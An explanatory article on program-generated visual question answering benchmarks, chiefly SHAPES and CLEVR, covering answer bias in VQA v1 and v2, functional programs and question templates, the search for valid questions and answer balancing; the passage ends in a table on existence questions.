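# Benchmarks generated from functional programs: how CLEVR works and what it can measure

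## What problem were program-generated benchmarks built to solve?

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a natural-language question about an image. For example, a system given a photograph of a kitchen and the question "How many chairs are there?" should return "4". The question can be about anything in the picture, so the system's designers cannot know beforehand which operations are needed to answer it. In *Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) consider this the main difference from older computer vision tasks such as object detection, where only the image changes.

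Researchers usually build benchmarks for answering questions about images by having some people write questions about photographs and other people answer them. Programs generate a smaller group of benchmarks. One program builds a scene, another defines a question about it, and running the question program on the scene gives the correct answer. SHAPES (2015) and CLEVR (2016) established this method for questions about images, in response to two complaints about the human-written datasets. Models could score well on those datasets without using the pictures, and accuracy scores didn't show why a model failed.

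### Answering without the image

The best-known collected dataset is VQA v1. For *VQA* (2015), Agrawal, Lu and colleagues took 204,721 photographs from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes, and asked online workers to write three questions about each that would stump a "smart robot". Ten other workers then answered each question. A model's answer scores min(n/3, 1), where n is the number of those ten workers who gave the same answer, so three matches are enough for full marks. People who saw the image scored 83.30% on this measure.

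The same team trained blind baselines, which are models that receive only the question. Their scores measure how much a model can gain from hints in a dataset, meaning anything other than the intended reasoning about the image that makes the right answer easier to guess. The team's better blind model, an LSTM (a neural network that reads a sentence word by word), scored 50.39%. Adding image features raised the score by about seven points, to 57.75%. In the team's breakdown by question type, image features lowered accuracy on questions that began "How many" from 43.78% to 40.33%.

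People who saw only the question scored 40.81%, about ten points below the blind network. The network is very unlikely to have had more common sense than people, so it had presumably learned patterns specific to this dataset.

Some of those patterns reflect the world. *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) notes that most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. *Visual Question Answering* (Kafle and Kanan, 2016), a second survey of that name, found 73 questions in VQA v1 about the colour of the trees, and the majority answer to 70 of them was "green". Other patterns arose because the workers wrote their questions with the picture in front of them, and people ask about what they can see. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (Agrawal, Batra and Parikh, 2016) gives the example "What covers the ground?", which workers asked only when snow covered the ground, so a model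 that always answers "snow" is always right. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) reports that answering "yes" to questions that begin "Do you see a", without reading further, is correct 87% of the time, and that "tennis" is correct for 41% of questions that begin "What sport is".

The scoring rule also rewarded guessing, because an answer earned full credit if at least three of the ten workers had given it. Kafle and Kanan calculated that "yes" was the majority answer to 58% of the yes/no questions, yet a model that always says "yes" scores 71% on them.

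Models did exploit these shortcuts. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh tested a standard model on 263 questions that were each paired with at least 25 different images. For 56% of the questions, the model gave the same answer on at least half the images.

Goyal and colleagues tried to repair VQA v1 by building VQA v2. A dataset can have as many "yes" answers as "no" answers overall, so that the distribution of answers, P(A), is even. The answers can still be predictable from the questions if P(A|Q), the distribution of answers given the question, is uneven, which is called question-conditional bias. In VQA v1, the answer to "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time, and the answer to "Is the man standing" was "no" 69% of the time. To reduce this bias, the team showed workers a question, its photograph and the 24 most similar photographs, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made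 sense but had a different answer. A blind model sees only the question, so it gives the same answer for both photographs and gets at least one wrong.

The repair worked in part. A blind LSTM trained on VQA v2 scored 44.26% overall, with 67.01% on yes/no questions and 27.37% on open ones (those that take neither yes/no nor a number). The corresponding figures on VQA v1 were about 78% and 30%, so the pairs lowered accuracy considerably on yes/no questions but only slightly on open ones. Models that used the image had also relied on the hints. The winner of the 2016 VQA challenge, trained on VQA v1, fell from 60.36% to 54.22% when Goyal and colleagues tested it on VQA v2.

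The supply of photographs limited this repair. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable partner among the 24 candidates. It is hard to find a banana that is not yellow, and COCO may contain no picture for which the answer to "is the woman flying?" is "yes". For about another 9%, the new picture turned out to have the same answer as the old one. Drawings are easier to adjust, and *Yin and Yang* (2015) had already used clip-art to produce pairs of nearly identical scenes with opposite answers to the same yes/no question. Nobody could edit photographs that freely when these datasets appeared, which was a large part of the appeal of artificial images.

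Not everyone agreed that the hints should be removed. Wu and colleagues record the criticism that balancing makes a dataset of supposedly realistic scenes less like the real world, where most bananas are yellow. Hudson and Manning likewise accept an educated guess as a legitimate strategy when there is nothing better to go on. That is a fair point about a system in use, but it has less force against a test of whether the system can see. A model that has only learned what colour bananas usually are will fail on a green one, and that failure won't show up in a test without green bananas.

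*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) compares such models to Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic before audiences in Germany in the early 1900s. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to movements his trainer made without knowing it. CLEVR, pronounced "clever", is named after the horse. The comparison fits VQA v1 fairly closely, because there too the questioner could see the answer, and asking about the snow gave it away.

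### One score for several kinds of failure

The second complaint, which would apply even to a benchmark without hints, is that a wrong answer doesn't show where the model failed. If a model gives the wrong number for "How many mugs are to the left of the laptop?", it may have mistaken a mug for a bowl, misread the question and counted the mugs on the right, or found the correct mugs and miscounted them. The benchmark records one error in each case, which is what Johnson and colleagues mean when they write that existing benchmarks "conflate multiple sources of error". Hudson and Manning attribute this to missing annotations. The datasets did not record the structure of each question, so researchers could not sort the failures by cause.

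An overall score also hides differences between models. Kafle and Kanan note that a large improvement on a rare type of question barely changes the overall score. Goyal and colleagues report that the best four entries in the 2016 challenge scored within 0.15 points of each other on yes/no questions, though the models were quite different.

A diagnostic dataset is a set of questions designed to locate weaknesses of this sort, with each question labeled by the abilities it requires. Two structures make these labels possible. A scene graph lists every object in an image, along with its attributes, position and relations to other objects. A functional program is a question written as a chain or tree of small operations, such as filter, relate and count, that a computer can run on a scene to get the answer.

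Johnson and colleagues give a short example for "How many red things are there?":

`count(filter_color(red, scene()))`

The program runs from the inside out. Take a scene graph that lists a red cube, a blue sphere and a red cylinder.

1. `scene()` returns all three objects.
2. `filter_color(red, …)` keeps the cube and the cylinder.
3. `count(…)` returns 2.

The program computes the answer, so no human has to look at the picture to supply it, and the intermediate results are recorded along with the final one. A researcher can also give a model the scene graph instead of the image, which rules out perception as the source of any remaining errors.

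Questions about artificial scenes date back at least to SHRDLU, a 1972 system that let a user move objects around a simulated world of blocks by typing instructions in English. DAQUAR, introduced in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes* (Malinowski and Fritz, 2014), is closer to the later benchmarks. It contains 12,468 questions written by people and 420 generated by filling eight sentence templates, such as "How many {color} {object} are in {image_id}?", with facts from annotated photographs of rooms.

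### SHAPES and the module network

Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) created SHAPES to test the model they introduced in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*. They wanted to show that a network could answer questions by assembling its answer from parts, but photographs gave them little opportunity because most questions about photographs ask for one or two pieces of information. When the team converted the VQA v1 training questions into the structures their model uses, none needed more than four parts.

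*VQA and Visual Reasoning* (2022) describes the images in SHAPES as 30 by 30 pixels, each showing a three-by-three grid of circles, squares and triangles in red, green or blue. The dataset has 244 distinct yes-or-no questions, each combining two to four attributes, shapes or relations, such as "Is there a red shape above a circle?" Each question comes with 64 images, making 15,616 question-image pairs. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025) reports a split of 14,592 pairs for training and 1,024 for testing.

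A neural module network has no fixed shape. It is a kit of small networks, the modules, and each question determines which of them to connect and in what order. Most modules in SHAPES pass each other attention maps, grids of numbers that are high where something relevant lies in the image. For the question about the red shape, the procedure goes like this:

- A standard grammar parser analyses the sentence, and hand-written rules turn the analysis into a layout.
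- `attend[red]` produces a map of the red shapes, and `attend[circle]` a map of the circles.
- `re-attend[above]` shifts the second map upwards, so that it marks the places above circles.
- `combine[and]` keeps the places that are high in both maps.
- `measure[is]` checks whether anything is left, and outputs "yes" or "no".

This layout has five modules, a number that Andreas and colleagues call the size of the question. The layout resembles a functional program, but its operations are learned. The module `attend[red]` starts out like any other module of its type. It learns to detect red because all the modules are trained together on questions, images and correct answers, and the same `attend[red]` is used for every question that mentions red.

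The team compared the module network with a baseline that always gives the more common answer and with VIS+LSTM, a standard model at the time that uses one LSTM to process the image features and the question together. They also trained the module network a second time without size-6 questions, the longest in the set. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Question size | Majority guess | VIS+LSTM | Module network | Module network, no size-6 questions in training |
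|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64.4 | 71.9 | 89.7 | 97.7 |
| 5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 92.4 | 91.1 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 89.7 |
| All | 63.0 | 65.3 | 90.6 | 90.8 |

On questions of size 5 and 6, VIS+LSTM has the same accuracy, to the decimal, as always guessing the majority answer, so it had apparently learned only to give the more common answer there. The module network scores 25 points higher overall. It also does well on the longest questions when they are left out of its training, scoring 89.7% on size 6, compared with 85.2% when they are included. This is an example of compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of parts that were each seen in training.

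That last result comes from a small test. If the team kept each question's 64 images together when they split the data, the 1,024 pairs cover only 16 questions. The overall scores of the majority guess, VIS+LSTM and the fully trained module network match their scores by size only if about two of those 16 questions were of size 6. (At those proportions the last column should average about 93, so one of its figures is probably wrong.) The rise of four and a half points may well be noise. It is more informative that accuracy did not collapse, though this was partly due to the parser, which supplied the unfamiliar layout, so the modules only had to function inside it.

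The parser was the weak point of the design. In *Learning to Reason*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2017) call such parsers "brittle" and replace them with a network that learns to predict the layout. Johnson and colleagues had tried a later module network on CLEVR and found that its parsing rules could not handle the longer questions.

The same architecture did much worse on photographs. Andreas and colleagues report that the module network by itself scored 42.7% on VQA v1, below the 48.8% of a blind LSTM, which never received the image. On yes/no questions the module network got 69.38%, slightly less than a model gets by always answering "yes". It became competitive, at 54.8%, only after they added an LSTM that read the whole question, partly to supply sensible guesses, such as "brown" for the colour of a bear. Parsing errors and overfitting explain some of the deficit. The result still bears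 on the case for generated tests, because anyone judging by VQA v1 scores would have preferred the blind LSTM to a model that computed its answer from the image in explicit steps.

SHAPES also contained hints to the answers. Always giving the more common answer scored 63.0%, where a balanced set would give 50%. Kafle and Kanan call SHAPES "completely balanced and free of bias" because, they say, every question goes with the same 64 images. Andreas and colleagues count 15,616 images, so it seems more likely that each question has 64 of its own. Neither arrangement would guarantee balance. Putting every question to the same images ensures that the answer can't be predicted from the image alone, but it does not make "yes" and "no" equally frequent for a given question. One of the sample questions in Kafle and Kanan's survey is "Is there a blue shape red?", and if every shape has a single colour,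 the answer is "no" for every grid.

Andreas and colleagues had restricted the answers to "yes" and "no" to make guessing useless, but one answer was still more common than the other, even though they controlled every picture and question. They did not report a blind baseline, which would have measured the hints in the wording. VIS+LSTM's accuracy of 65.3% suggests that a network of that kind gained little from these hints beyond what it gained by favoring the more common answer. Johnson and colleagues, who generated nearly a million questions for CLEVR a year later, balanced the answers in a separate step.

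## How does a functional program produce a question and its correct answer?

CLEVR's generator creates a list of the objects in a scene before it draws the picture, and it builds its questions from the same list. Whether the answers are correct therefore depends on the generator's definitions and checks.

### Building a scene

An object in CLEVR is a cube, sphere or cylinder. It is small or large, is made of shiny "metal" or matte "rubber", and has one of eight colours (gray, red, blue, green, brown, purple, cyan or yellow), which makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 96 kinds of object. For each scene, the generator picks a random number of objects between three and ten and gives each a random shape, size, material and colour.

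*CLEVR Image Generation*, the documentation of the drawing code, describes how the program places objects one at a time at random positions. The program accepts a position if the object's centre is at least a minimum distance from the centres of all the others, and if a minimum margin separates it from each of them both from left to right and from front to back. If it finds no such position after a set number of attempts, it deletes every object and starts again. Without the margins, two objects could be almost level, and nobody could see the correct answer to a question about which one is further left.

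The 3D graphics program Blender then renders the image. Every scene starts from the same ground plane, camera and lamps, and the generator shifts the camera and lamps slightly at random. To check that no object is completely hidden behind another, the generator first makes an unshaded test image in which each object has its own colour, and counts the pixels of each colour. Each object must cover at least 100 of the 76,800 pixels in a 320 by 240 image. Rendering takes about four seconds per image on one graphics card, so the dataset's 100,000 images would take one card between four and five days.

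The words "left", "right", "behind" and "in front" need exact definitions before a program can use them. In ordinary speech their meaning depends on the viewpoint and the context, and Johnson and colleagues found it difficult to generate questions that respected this. They settled for geometry. Take the direction in which the camera points and flatten it onto the ground to get a vector b. If p(X) and p(Y) are the positions of two objects on the ground, X is behind Y when

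b · p(X) > b · p(Y),

which means that X lies further along b. "In front" is the reverse, and "left" and "right" work the same way with a sideways vector.

Under this definition, it doesn't matter how far apart two objects are or whether they line up. A cube at the left edge of the picture is "behind" a sphere at the right edge if it stands slightly further back, although few people would describe it that way. The margins rule out ties, so in any pair, one object is to the left of the other and one is behind the other. The generator stores these relations in the scene graph.

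### The operations

Johnson and colleagues build every question from 26 basic operations. Each operation accepts and returns particular types of data and can also consult the scene graph.

| Operation | Input | Output | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| `scene` | nothing | set of objects | every object in the scene |
| `filter_size`, `filter_color`, `filter_material`, `filter_shape` | set of objects, value | set of objects | the objects that have that value |
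| `unique` | set of objects | one object | the only object in the set; otherwise it raises an error |
| `relate` | one object, relation | set of objects | everything left of, right of, behind or in front of the object |
| `same_size`, `same_color`, `same_material`, `same_shape` | one object | set of objects | all other objects that share the attribute |
| `AND`, `OR` | two sets of objects | set of objects | the objects in both sets, or in either |
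| `count` | set of objects | number from 0 to 10 | the size of the set |
| `exist` | set of objects | yes or no | "yes" if the set is not empty |
| `query_size`, `query_color`, `query_material`, `query_shape` | one object | value | the object's attribute |
| `equal_integer`, `less_than`, `greater_than` | two numbers | yes or no | the result of the comparison |
| `equal_size`, `equal_color`, `equal_material`, `equal_shape` | two values | yes or no | "yes" if the values match |

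The types limit which operations can follow one another. `filter_color` returns a set and `query_color` accepts a single object, so `unique` has to come between them. `unique` corresponds to the word "the" in a sentence. Someone who asks about "the blue cylinder" assumes there is exactly one, and `unique` checks that assumption against the scene.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a scene contains five objects. From left to right they are A, a large red metal cube; B, a small red rubber sphere; C, a large blue rubber cylinder; D, a small blue metal cube; and E, a small green rubber cube. The question is "What color is the metal cube right of the blue cylinder?", and its program is:

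`query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube, filter_material(metal, relate(right, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, filter_color(blue, scene()))))))))`

The generator runs it from the inside out.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `scene` | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | `filter_color(blue)` | C, D |
| 3 | `filter_shape(cylinder)` | C |
| 4 | `unique` | C, now as a single object |
| 5 | `relate(right)` | D, E |
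| 6 | `filter_material(metal)` | D |
| 7 | `filter_shape(cube)` | D |
| 8 | `unique` | D, now as a single object |
| 9 | `query_color` | blue |

This program is a chain in which each operation passes its result to the next, but other programs branch. The program for "How many cubes are right of the red sphere and left of the green cube?" has two branches. One finds the red sphere and returns everything to its right (C, D and E), and the other finds the green cube and returns everything to its left (A, B, C and D). `AND` keeps the objects in both sets (C and D), `filter_shape(cube)` keeps D, and `count` returns 1.

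A question's size is the number of operations in its program, which is nine for the chain above. The shortest samples that Johnson and colleagues print, such as "The ball has what size?", have size 4, and the longest have size 20. A model may not need every step to answer a large question correctly. In the example, a model that mistakenly reported the cylinder's colour would also answer "blue".

### Questions that fail

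A small change to the example produces a question that the generator must reject. "What color is the cube right of the blue cylinder?" runs normally through `relate(right)`, which returns D and E. Both are cubes, so the next `unique` receives two objects and raises an error. The question has no single correct answer because one cube is blue and the other is green. Johnson and colleagues call such questions ill-posed. A description that fits no object, such as "the sphere right of the blue cylinder" in this scene, fails at the same `unique` step.

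A grammatical question can still be invalid for a particular scene. *Learning by Asking Questions* (2017), which has a model generate its own questions about CLEVR images, lists several ways this can happen. The question may refer to an absent object, give an object the wrong property, assume a relation that doesn't hold, or be ambiguous. These problems depend on the scene, so checking the wording alone can't detect them.

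A question can be ill-posed only if it singles out an object. `count` and `exist` accept a set of any size, so neither can make a question ill-posed. "How many cubes are right of the blue cylinder?" uses `count` and has the answer 2, but it would be ill-posed if the scene had a second blue cylinder, because "the blue cylinder" must pick out one object.

A different change leaves the question answerable but makes it too easy. In "What color is the rubber cube right of the blue cylinder?", the program finds D and E to the right of the cylinder, keeps E as the only rubber cube, and correctly returns "green". But E is the only rubber cube in the scene, so a model can find it while ignoring the cylinder and the word "right". Johnson and colleagues call this a degenerate question. It would enter the dataset labeled as a test of spatial relations without testing them. The original question avoids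 the problem because the scene has two metal cubes, A and D, and the question distinguishes them only by their relation to the cylinder.

CLEVR allows some unnecessary words in its questions. There is only one cylinder in the scene, so "blue" in "the blue cylinder" adds nothing, and neither does "cube" in "the metal cube", because D is the only metal object on that side. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Super-CLEVR* that the original generator leaves in redundant attributes from random sampling but removes redundant relations. They point out that people also over-specify when they identify an object. A redundant attribute weakens the test only slightly, whereas a redundant relation removes a whole step of the reasoning.

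### Question families

The operations can combine into infinitely many programs, most of which would make strange questions. Johnson and colleagues therefore chose 90 program structures by hand and built a question family around each. Each family has one program template and, on average, four sentence templates that express it. The team wrote one or two of the sentence templates for each family and paid online workers to rephrase them. CLEVR's questions come from roughly 360 sentence templates in total.

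The example belongs to a family that asks for the colour of one object in relation to another. With the parameter names spelled out, one of its sentence templates looks like this:

`What color is the <size2> <color2> <material2> <shape2> [that is] <relation> the <size1> <color1> <material1> <shape1>?`

The generator fills in each parameter with a value or leaves it empty. Here `<color1>` is "blue", `<shape1>` is "cylinder", `<relation>` is "right", `<material2>` is "metal" and `<shape2>` is "cube", and the rest are empty. Empty parameters disappear from the sentence, except that an empty shape becomes "thing". Their filters disappear from the program too.

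*CLEVR Question Generation*, the documentation of the question code, shows that the program template is more compact than the finished program. For this family it has only four nodes:

- `scene` stays as it is.
- `filter_unique` expands into the filters for the first object, followed by `unique`. In the example it becomes steps 2 to 4.
- `relate_filter_unique` expands into `relate`, the filters for the second object and another `unique`, which are steps 5 to 8.
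- `query_color` stays as it is.

Some ways of filling in a template would give the answer away. If `<color2>` were "blue", the template could produce "What color is the blue cube right of the cylinder?", so the question family has a constraint that keeps `<color2>` empty. A second type of constraint requires two parts of a program to return different results, which prevents questions such as "Are there an equal number of spheres and balls?", where both halves refer to the same objects.

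The code can vary a question's wording by replacing "cube" with "block", "sphere" with "ball", "small" with "tiny", "rubber" with "matte" and "metal" with "shiny" or "metallic". It also drops text in square brackets half the time. The substitutions change only the sentence, not the program. An earlier version of the question code, which Johnson posted on GitHub as jcjohnson, has three words for "metal", two for "cube" and three phrases for "right". With the optional "that is", this template can express the example in 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 ways, including "What color is the shiny block that is on the right side of the blue cylinder?"

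### Searching for a usable question

A template can be filled in too many ways for the generator to fill it at random, run the program, and try again whenever the question is ill-posed or degenerate. Counting "empty" as an option, the first object in the example's family has 3 sizes, 9 colours, 3 materials and 4 shapes, which makes 324 possible descriptions. There are 4 relations, and the second object has 36 possible descriptions because its colour must stay empty. The template can therefore be filled in 324 × 4 × 36 = 46,656 ways for a single scene. The largest templates have 19 parameters, enough for four objects and the three relations between them, and a colour question of that form can be filled in about 78 billion ways.

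In the five-object scene, most of the 324 descriptions of the first object are useless because 261 fit nothing and 11 fit more than one object. The other 52 fit exactly one.

Johnson and colleagues solved this with a depth-first search, which fills in a template piece by piece and abandons a partial question as soon as it can no longer lead anywhere. If a scene has no spheres, the search never considers what might stand to the right of "the sphere". In Johnson's earlier version, the procedure works as follows:

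1. Begin with an unfinished question that contains only `scene`.
2. Take the most recently added unfinished question and run its program as far as it goes. Discard the question if the program fails or breaks one of the family's constraints.
3. If the template has another node, list the fillings for that node that suit the scene, shuffle them, and add one extended question for each.
4. If the template is complete, compare the answer with those already given in this family, so that no answer becomes too common, and keep or discard the question accordingly.
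5. Stop when there are enough questions, and otherwise return to step 2.

The code builds the list in step 3 from the scene. An object has four attributes, and a description can mention or omit each one, so there are 16 ways to describe each object. The code collects these descriptions for all the objects and, where the template calls for `unique`, keeps only those that fit exactly one object. It never generates the 261 descriptions that fit no object in the scene.

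Suppose the search has chosen "the blue cylinder" and the relation "right". Of the 36 descriptions available for the second object, 24 fit neither D nor E, and four fit both ("thing", "small thing", "cube" and "small cube"). These 28 would make the question ill-posed. The other eight each fit only one of the two objects, but four of them would identify it without mentioning the cylinder ("rubber cube", "small rubber cube", "small metal thing" and "small metal cube"). The remaining four, "metal thing", "metal cube", "rubber thing" and "small rubber thing", make good questions.

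The code recognises an unnecessary relation by comparing the objects that fit a description in the whole scene with those that fit it on the chosen side. The scene has two metal cubes, A and D, but only D is to the right of the cylinder, so the relation makes a difference. The only rubber cube, E, is also to the right of the cylinder, so the relation is redundant when the description is "rubber cube".

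Johnson's earlier version allows some redundant relations, up to a tenth of the options at steps like this one. Li and colleagues describe CLEVR as free of redundant relations, so the final version may have been stricter. If it was not, a small share of CLEVR's spatial questions can be answered without the relation they mention.

### The finished dataset

By default, the code aims for ten questions per image, each from a different family. The earlier version tries the least-used families first to spread the questions evenly among them. For 100,000 images this should give a million questions, but CLEVR has 999,968. According to the documentation, an image gets fewer questions when the search can't find valid ways to fill enough templates, which probably explains the missing 32.

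| | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 70,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| Questions | 699,989 | 149,991 | 149,988 | 999,968 |
| Unique questions | 608,607 | 140,448 | 140,352 | 853,554 |
| Unique questions also in training set | – | 17,338 | 17,335 | – |

About 12% of the unique test questions also occur word for word in the training set. This matters less than it would in an ordinary exam, because the test images are new. The answer to "How many red cubes are there?" can be 2 in training and 0 in the test, so a model that has memorised the question still needs the image to answer it.

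The most common questions ask for an object's attribute, with size, colour, material and shape accounting for about 9% each. Another 24% ask for a count, 13% ask whether something exists, about 16% compare the attributes of two objects, and about 8% compare two counts. Johnson and colleagues published the scene graphs, programs and answers for the training and validation sets but withheld them for the test set.

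### Where control over the labels ends

Johnson and colleagues write that their method requires "complete control over the dataset". The generator assigns every attribute and position itself, so E is green because the generator made it green, and the scene graph includes every object. An annotator labelling photographs, by contrast, might call a teal mug blue or overlook a chair under a table. General knowledge doesn't help in guessing an object's colour in CLEVR, since the colours are random and a cube has no usual colour.

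The control doesn't extend to how people see the picture or understand the words. A large sphere at the back may take up less of the image than a small one at the front, but its label is still "large". An object that only just meets the 100-pixel minimum counts as much as any other in the answer to "How many things are there?" The formula also defines the cube at the left edge of the picture as "behind" the sphere at the right edge.

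People mostly agree with the generated answers. Johnson and colleagues had three online workers answer each of 5,500 test questions, and the majority answer matched the label 92.6% of the time. Agreement was 96.6% on questions about whether something exists, 86.7% on counting, and 79% on whether two groups are equal in number. If odd definitions or hidden objects caused most of the disagreement, agreement should be low on existence questions too. Miscounting seems a more likely cause, although these scores can't rule out some disputed labels.

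People also have to make sure that each sentence matches its program, because the generator runs the program but can't check that the English means the same thing. The word "other" caused some mismatches. For example, "How many other cubes are the same size as the sphere?" suggests that the sphere is a cube. The documentation mentions rules that replace or delete "other" in some sentences to reduce ambiguity.

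Finally, a perfect scene graph doesn't protect against mistakes in the code that writes the questions. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one measure of how common such mistakes can be. The study tested how well various methods estimate the uncertainty of vision-language models, which are general models that take images and text and answer in text. For part of it, the researchers wrote their own templates and generated 600 new questions about CLEVR scenes, 150 of each of four types. Their code computed the answers from the scene graphs and checked for ambiguous questions, but they still removed 138 questions, or 23%, after auditing the results against the same scene graphs.

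| Question type | Generated | Removed | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute of an object | 150 | 23 | description fits several objects |
| Relation between objects | 150 | 94 | description fits several objects (70); several correct answers (24) |
| Existence | 150 | 21 | answer contradicts the scene |
| Counting | 150 | 0 | – |

Most of the removed questions are ill-posed in the way that "the cube right of the blue cylinder" is. Nearly two thirds of the relation questions failed, while counting questions, which accept any number of objects, had no errors. The 21 existence questions instead had false answers. The team's code was supposed to generate some of these questions about absent objects, so it may have labeled them "no" when the object was present.

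Wang and colleagues tested their own generator, so their audit doesn't show that a quarter of CLEVR's questions are faulty. CLEVR's `unique` operation exists to stop the most common error they found. But the audit shows that correct scene labels are not enough to make correct questions, even for a team that knew about the danger and had a check in place. The scene graphs did make the errors easy to find. An audit of questions about photographs would have required people to look at every picture again.

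Wang and colleagues also used the scene graphs to deliberately make ill-posed questions. In a scene with a yellow metal object and another metal object of a different shape, they shortened "What shape is the yellow metal object?" to "What shape is the metal object?" They made 131 such edits and paired each with a similar edit that left only one correct answer. For two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 4 12B, the share of edits that increased uncertainty was about 28 percentage points higher for the ambiguous edits than for the harmless ones.

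## How are hints to the answer removed, and how is the removal checked?

A generated answer can be correct and still be easy to guess. A program computed every answer in SHAPES, yet a model that always gave the more common answer scored 63.0%. Benchmark designers therefore have to look for hints, remove those they can, and measure how much the remaining ones help a model guess.

### Four sources of hints

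Some answers are more common than others. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that "2" is the answer to more than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, a set of template-based questions about videos of rooms. CLEVR's generator limits this problem by balancing the answers within each question family.

The wording of a question can also point to its answer. This is the question-conditional bias seen in VQA v1. CLEVR's template constraints prevent blatant cases, such as "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?", an example from *CLEVR Question Generation*. For less obvious cases, the generator again uses balancing, this time of the answers within each question family. Questions in a family share their sentence structure, so if the family's answers are evenly distributed, recognising the structure doesn't help a model guess.

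World knowledge can also hint at the answer. A language model can give a good answer to "How tall is the refrigerator?", one of Brown and colleagues' examples, because it has read about refrigerators. CLEVR assigns objects' attributes at random, so there are no such facts to recall. This is part of what Johnson and colleagues mean by calling the information in each image "complete and exclusive".

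Finally, the options in a multiple-choice question can hint at the answer. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *MMGist* that sometimes only one option is plausible, whatever the picture shows. The correct option can also follow a pattern across questions. CV-Bench, another template-based benchmark, asks which of two objects is closer to the camera. Brown and colleagues found that books were closer in 60 of the 64 questions that offered them, and a bookcase was closer in none of 42. CLEVR questions have no answer options. They all share a vocabulary of 28 answers: "yes", "no", eight colours, three shapes, two sizes, two materials and the numbers from 0 to 10. A model can still tell from "What size" that only two of the 28 make sense, so guessing between them will be right half the time.

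### Balancing the answers

Rejection sampling makes answers even by throwing away questions whose answers are too common. Let p(a) be the share of candidate questions that have the answer a, and let min_b p(b) be the share of the rarest answer. Keep each candidate with probability

min_b p(b) / p(a).

The share of all candidates that have the answer a and survive is then

p(a) × min_b p(b) / p(a) = min_b p(b),

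which is the same for every answer.

Suppose 70% of the candidate questions have the answer "yes" and 30% "no". The generator keeps each "no" question with probability 0.3/0.3 = 1 and each "yes" question with probability 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. Out of 1,000 candidates, it keeps all 300 "no" questions and about 300 of the 700 "yes" questions, and discards the other 400.

The method discards most candidates when an answer is rare. With k possible answers, the share that survives is k times the rarest answer's share, or k × min_b p(b). If the rarest of eleven answers came up once in 10,000 candidates, only 11 in 10,000 would survive.

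The formula also requires the generator to know p(a) beforehand. The earlier version of CLEVR's question code, which jcjohnson posted, avoids this by keeping a running count of the answers in each family. When the search completes a question, the code rejects it if the number of earlier questions with the same answer is more than

- 1.1 times the count of the family's second most common answer, or
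- 5 times the median count of the family's answers, where a median below 5 counts as 5.

After a rejection, the search tries other ways of filling in the template, so the image often still gets a question from that family, but with a different answer.

For yes/no questions, the 1.1 limit works almost as well as the formula. If a family has 20 questions with the answer "no", the code accepts questions with the answer "yes" until there are 23 of them. As the counts grow, the share of the more common answer can't rise much above 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%.

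For counting questions the limits are much looser. The 1.1 limit keeps the most common answer close to the runner-up but does nothing for the nine answers below them. That leaves the median limit, which turned out to have little effect on the finished dataset. A user of the released code reported on GitHub how often each answer occurs in one of CLEVR's counting families:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
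|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 2,555 | 2,658 | 1,911 | 579 | 136 | 52 | 17 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The released code has the same median limit. The median of the eleven counts is 52, so no answer should have occurred more than about 260 times, but four did. One of the developers replied that several machines had generated the questions in separate batches. The developer suspected that this was the reason, since the limits applied only within a batch.

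The arithmetic supports that explanation. Johnson's earlier version of the code resets its counts every 250 scenes by default. If the final run did the same, the 70,000 training scenes made 280 batches. The family in the table has 7,911 questions, about as many as one would expect for one of 90 families in the training set. That is about 28 questions per batch, of which about nine would have the answer "1", and the median limit only starts to reject an answer after it has been used 25 times. The 1.1 limit did work, as the counts for "1" and "0" are within 5% of each other.

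Larger batches would have helped, but no amount of rejection could have made the answers in this family evenly distributed. A scene has three to ten objects and a counting question usually describes only some of them, so high numbers are rare. Giving equal shares to the nine answers that do occur would mean keeping one question for each, or nine out of 7,911. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler only pushes counting questions towards an even distribution. Hudson and Manning later made a similar compromise for questions about photographs, smoothing the distribution of answers without making it uniform.

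### Why a balanced family can still be predictable

Balancing a family controls how often each answer occurs in the family as a whole. A blind model reads the individual question, though, and can base its guess on any detail of the wording. For a question q, let P(q) be the share of the dataset that has this wording and P(a|q) the probability of the answer a given the wording. The best a blind model can do is to give the most probable answer to each question, so its highest possible accuracy is

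Σ_q P(q) × max_a P(a|q).

Suppose half the questions in a family are short and half are long. The answer is "yes" for 70% of the short questions and 30% of the long ones. Overall, "yes" and "no" are equally common, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. But a model that answers "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones is right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 70% of the time.

Existence questions in CLEVR tend to behave like this because a longer description is less likely to fit any object. In the five-object scene from the earlier worked example, 63 of the 324 possible descriptions of an object fit at least one object.

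| Attributes mentioned | Descriptions | Fit something | "Yes" before balancing | "Yes" after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 15 | 10 | 67% | 89% |
| 2 | 72 | 27 | 38% | 71% |
| 3 | 140 | 20 | 14% | 41% |
| 4 | 96 | 5 | 5% | 19% |

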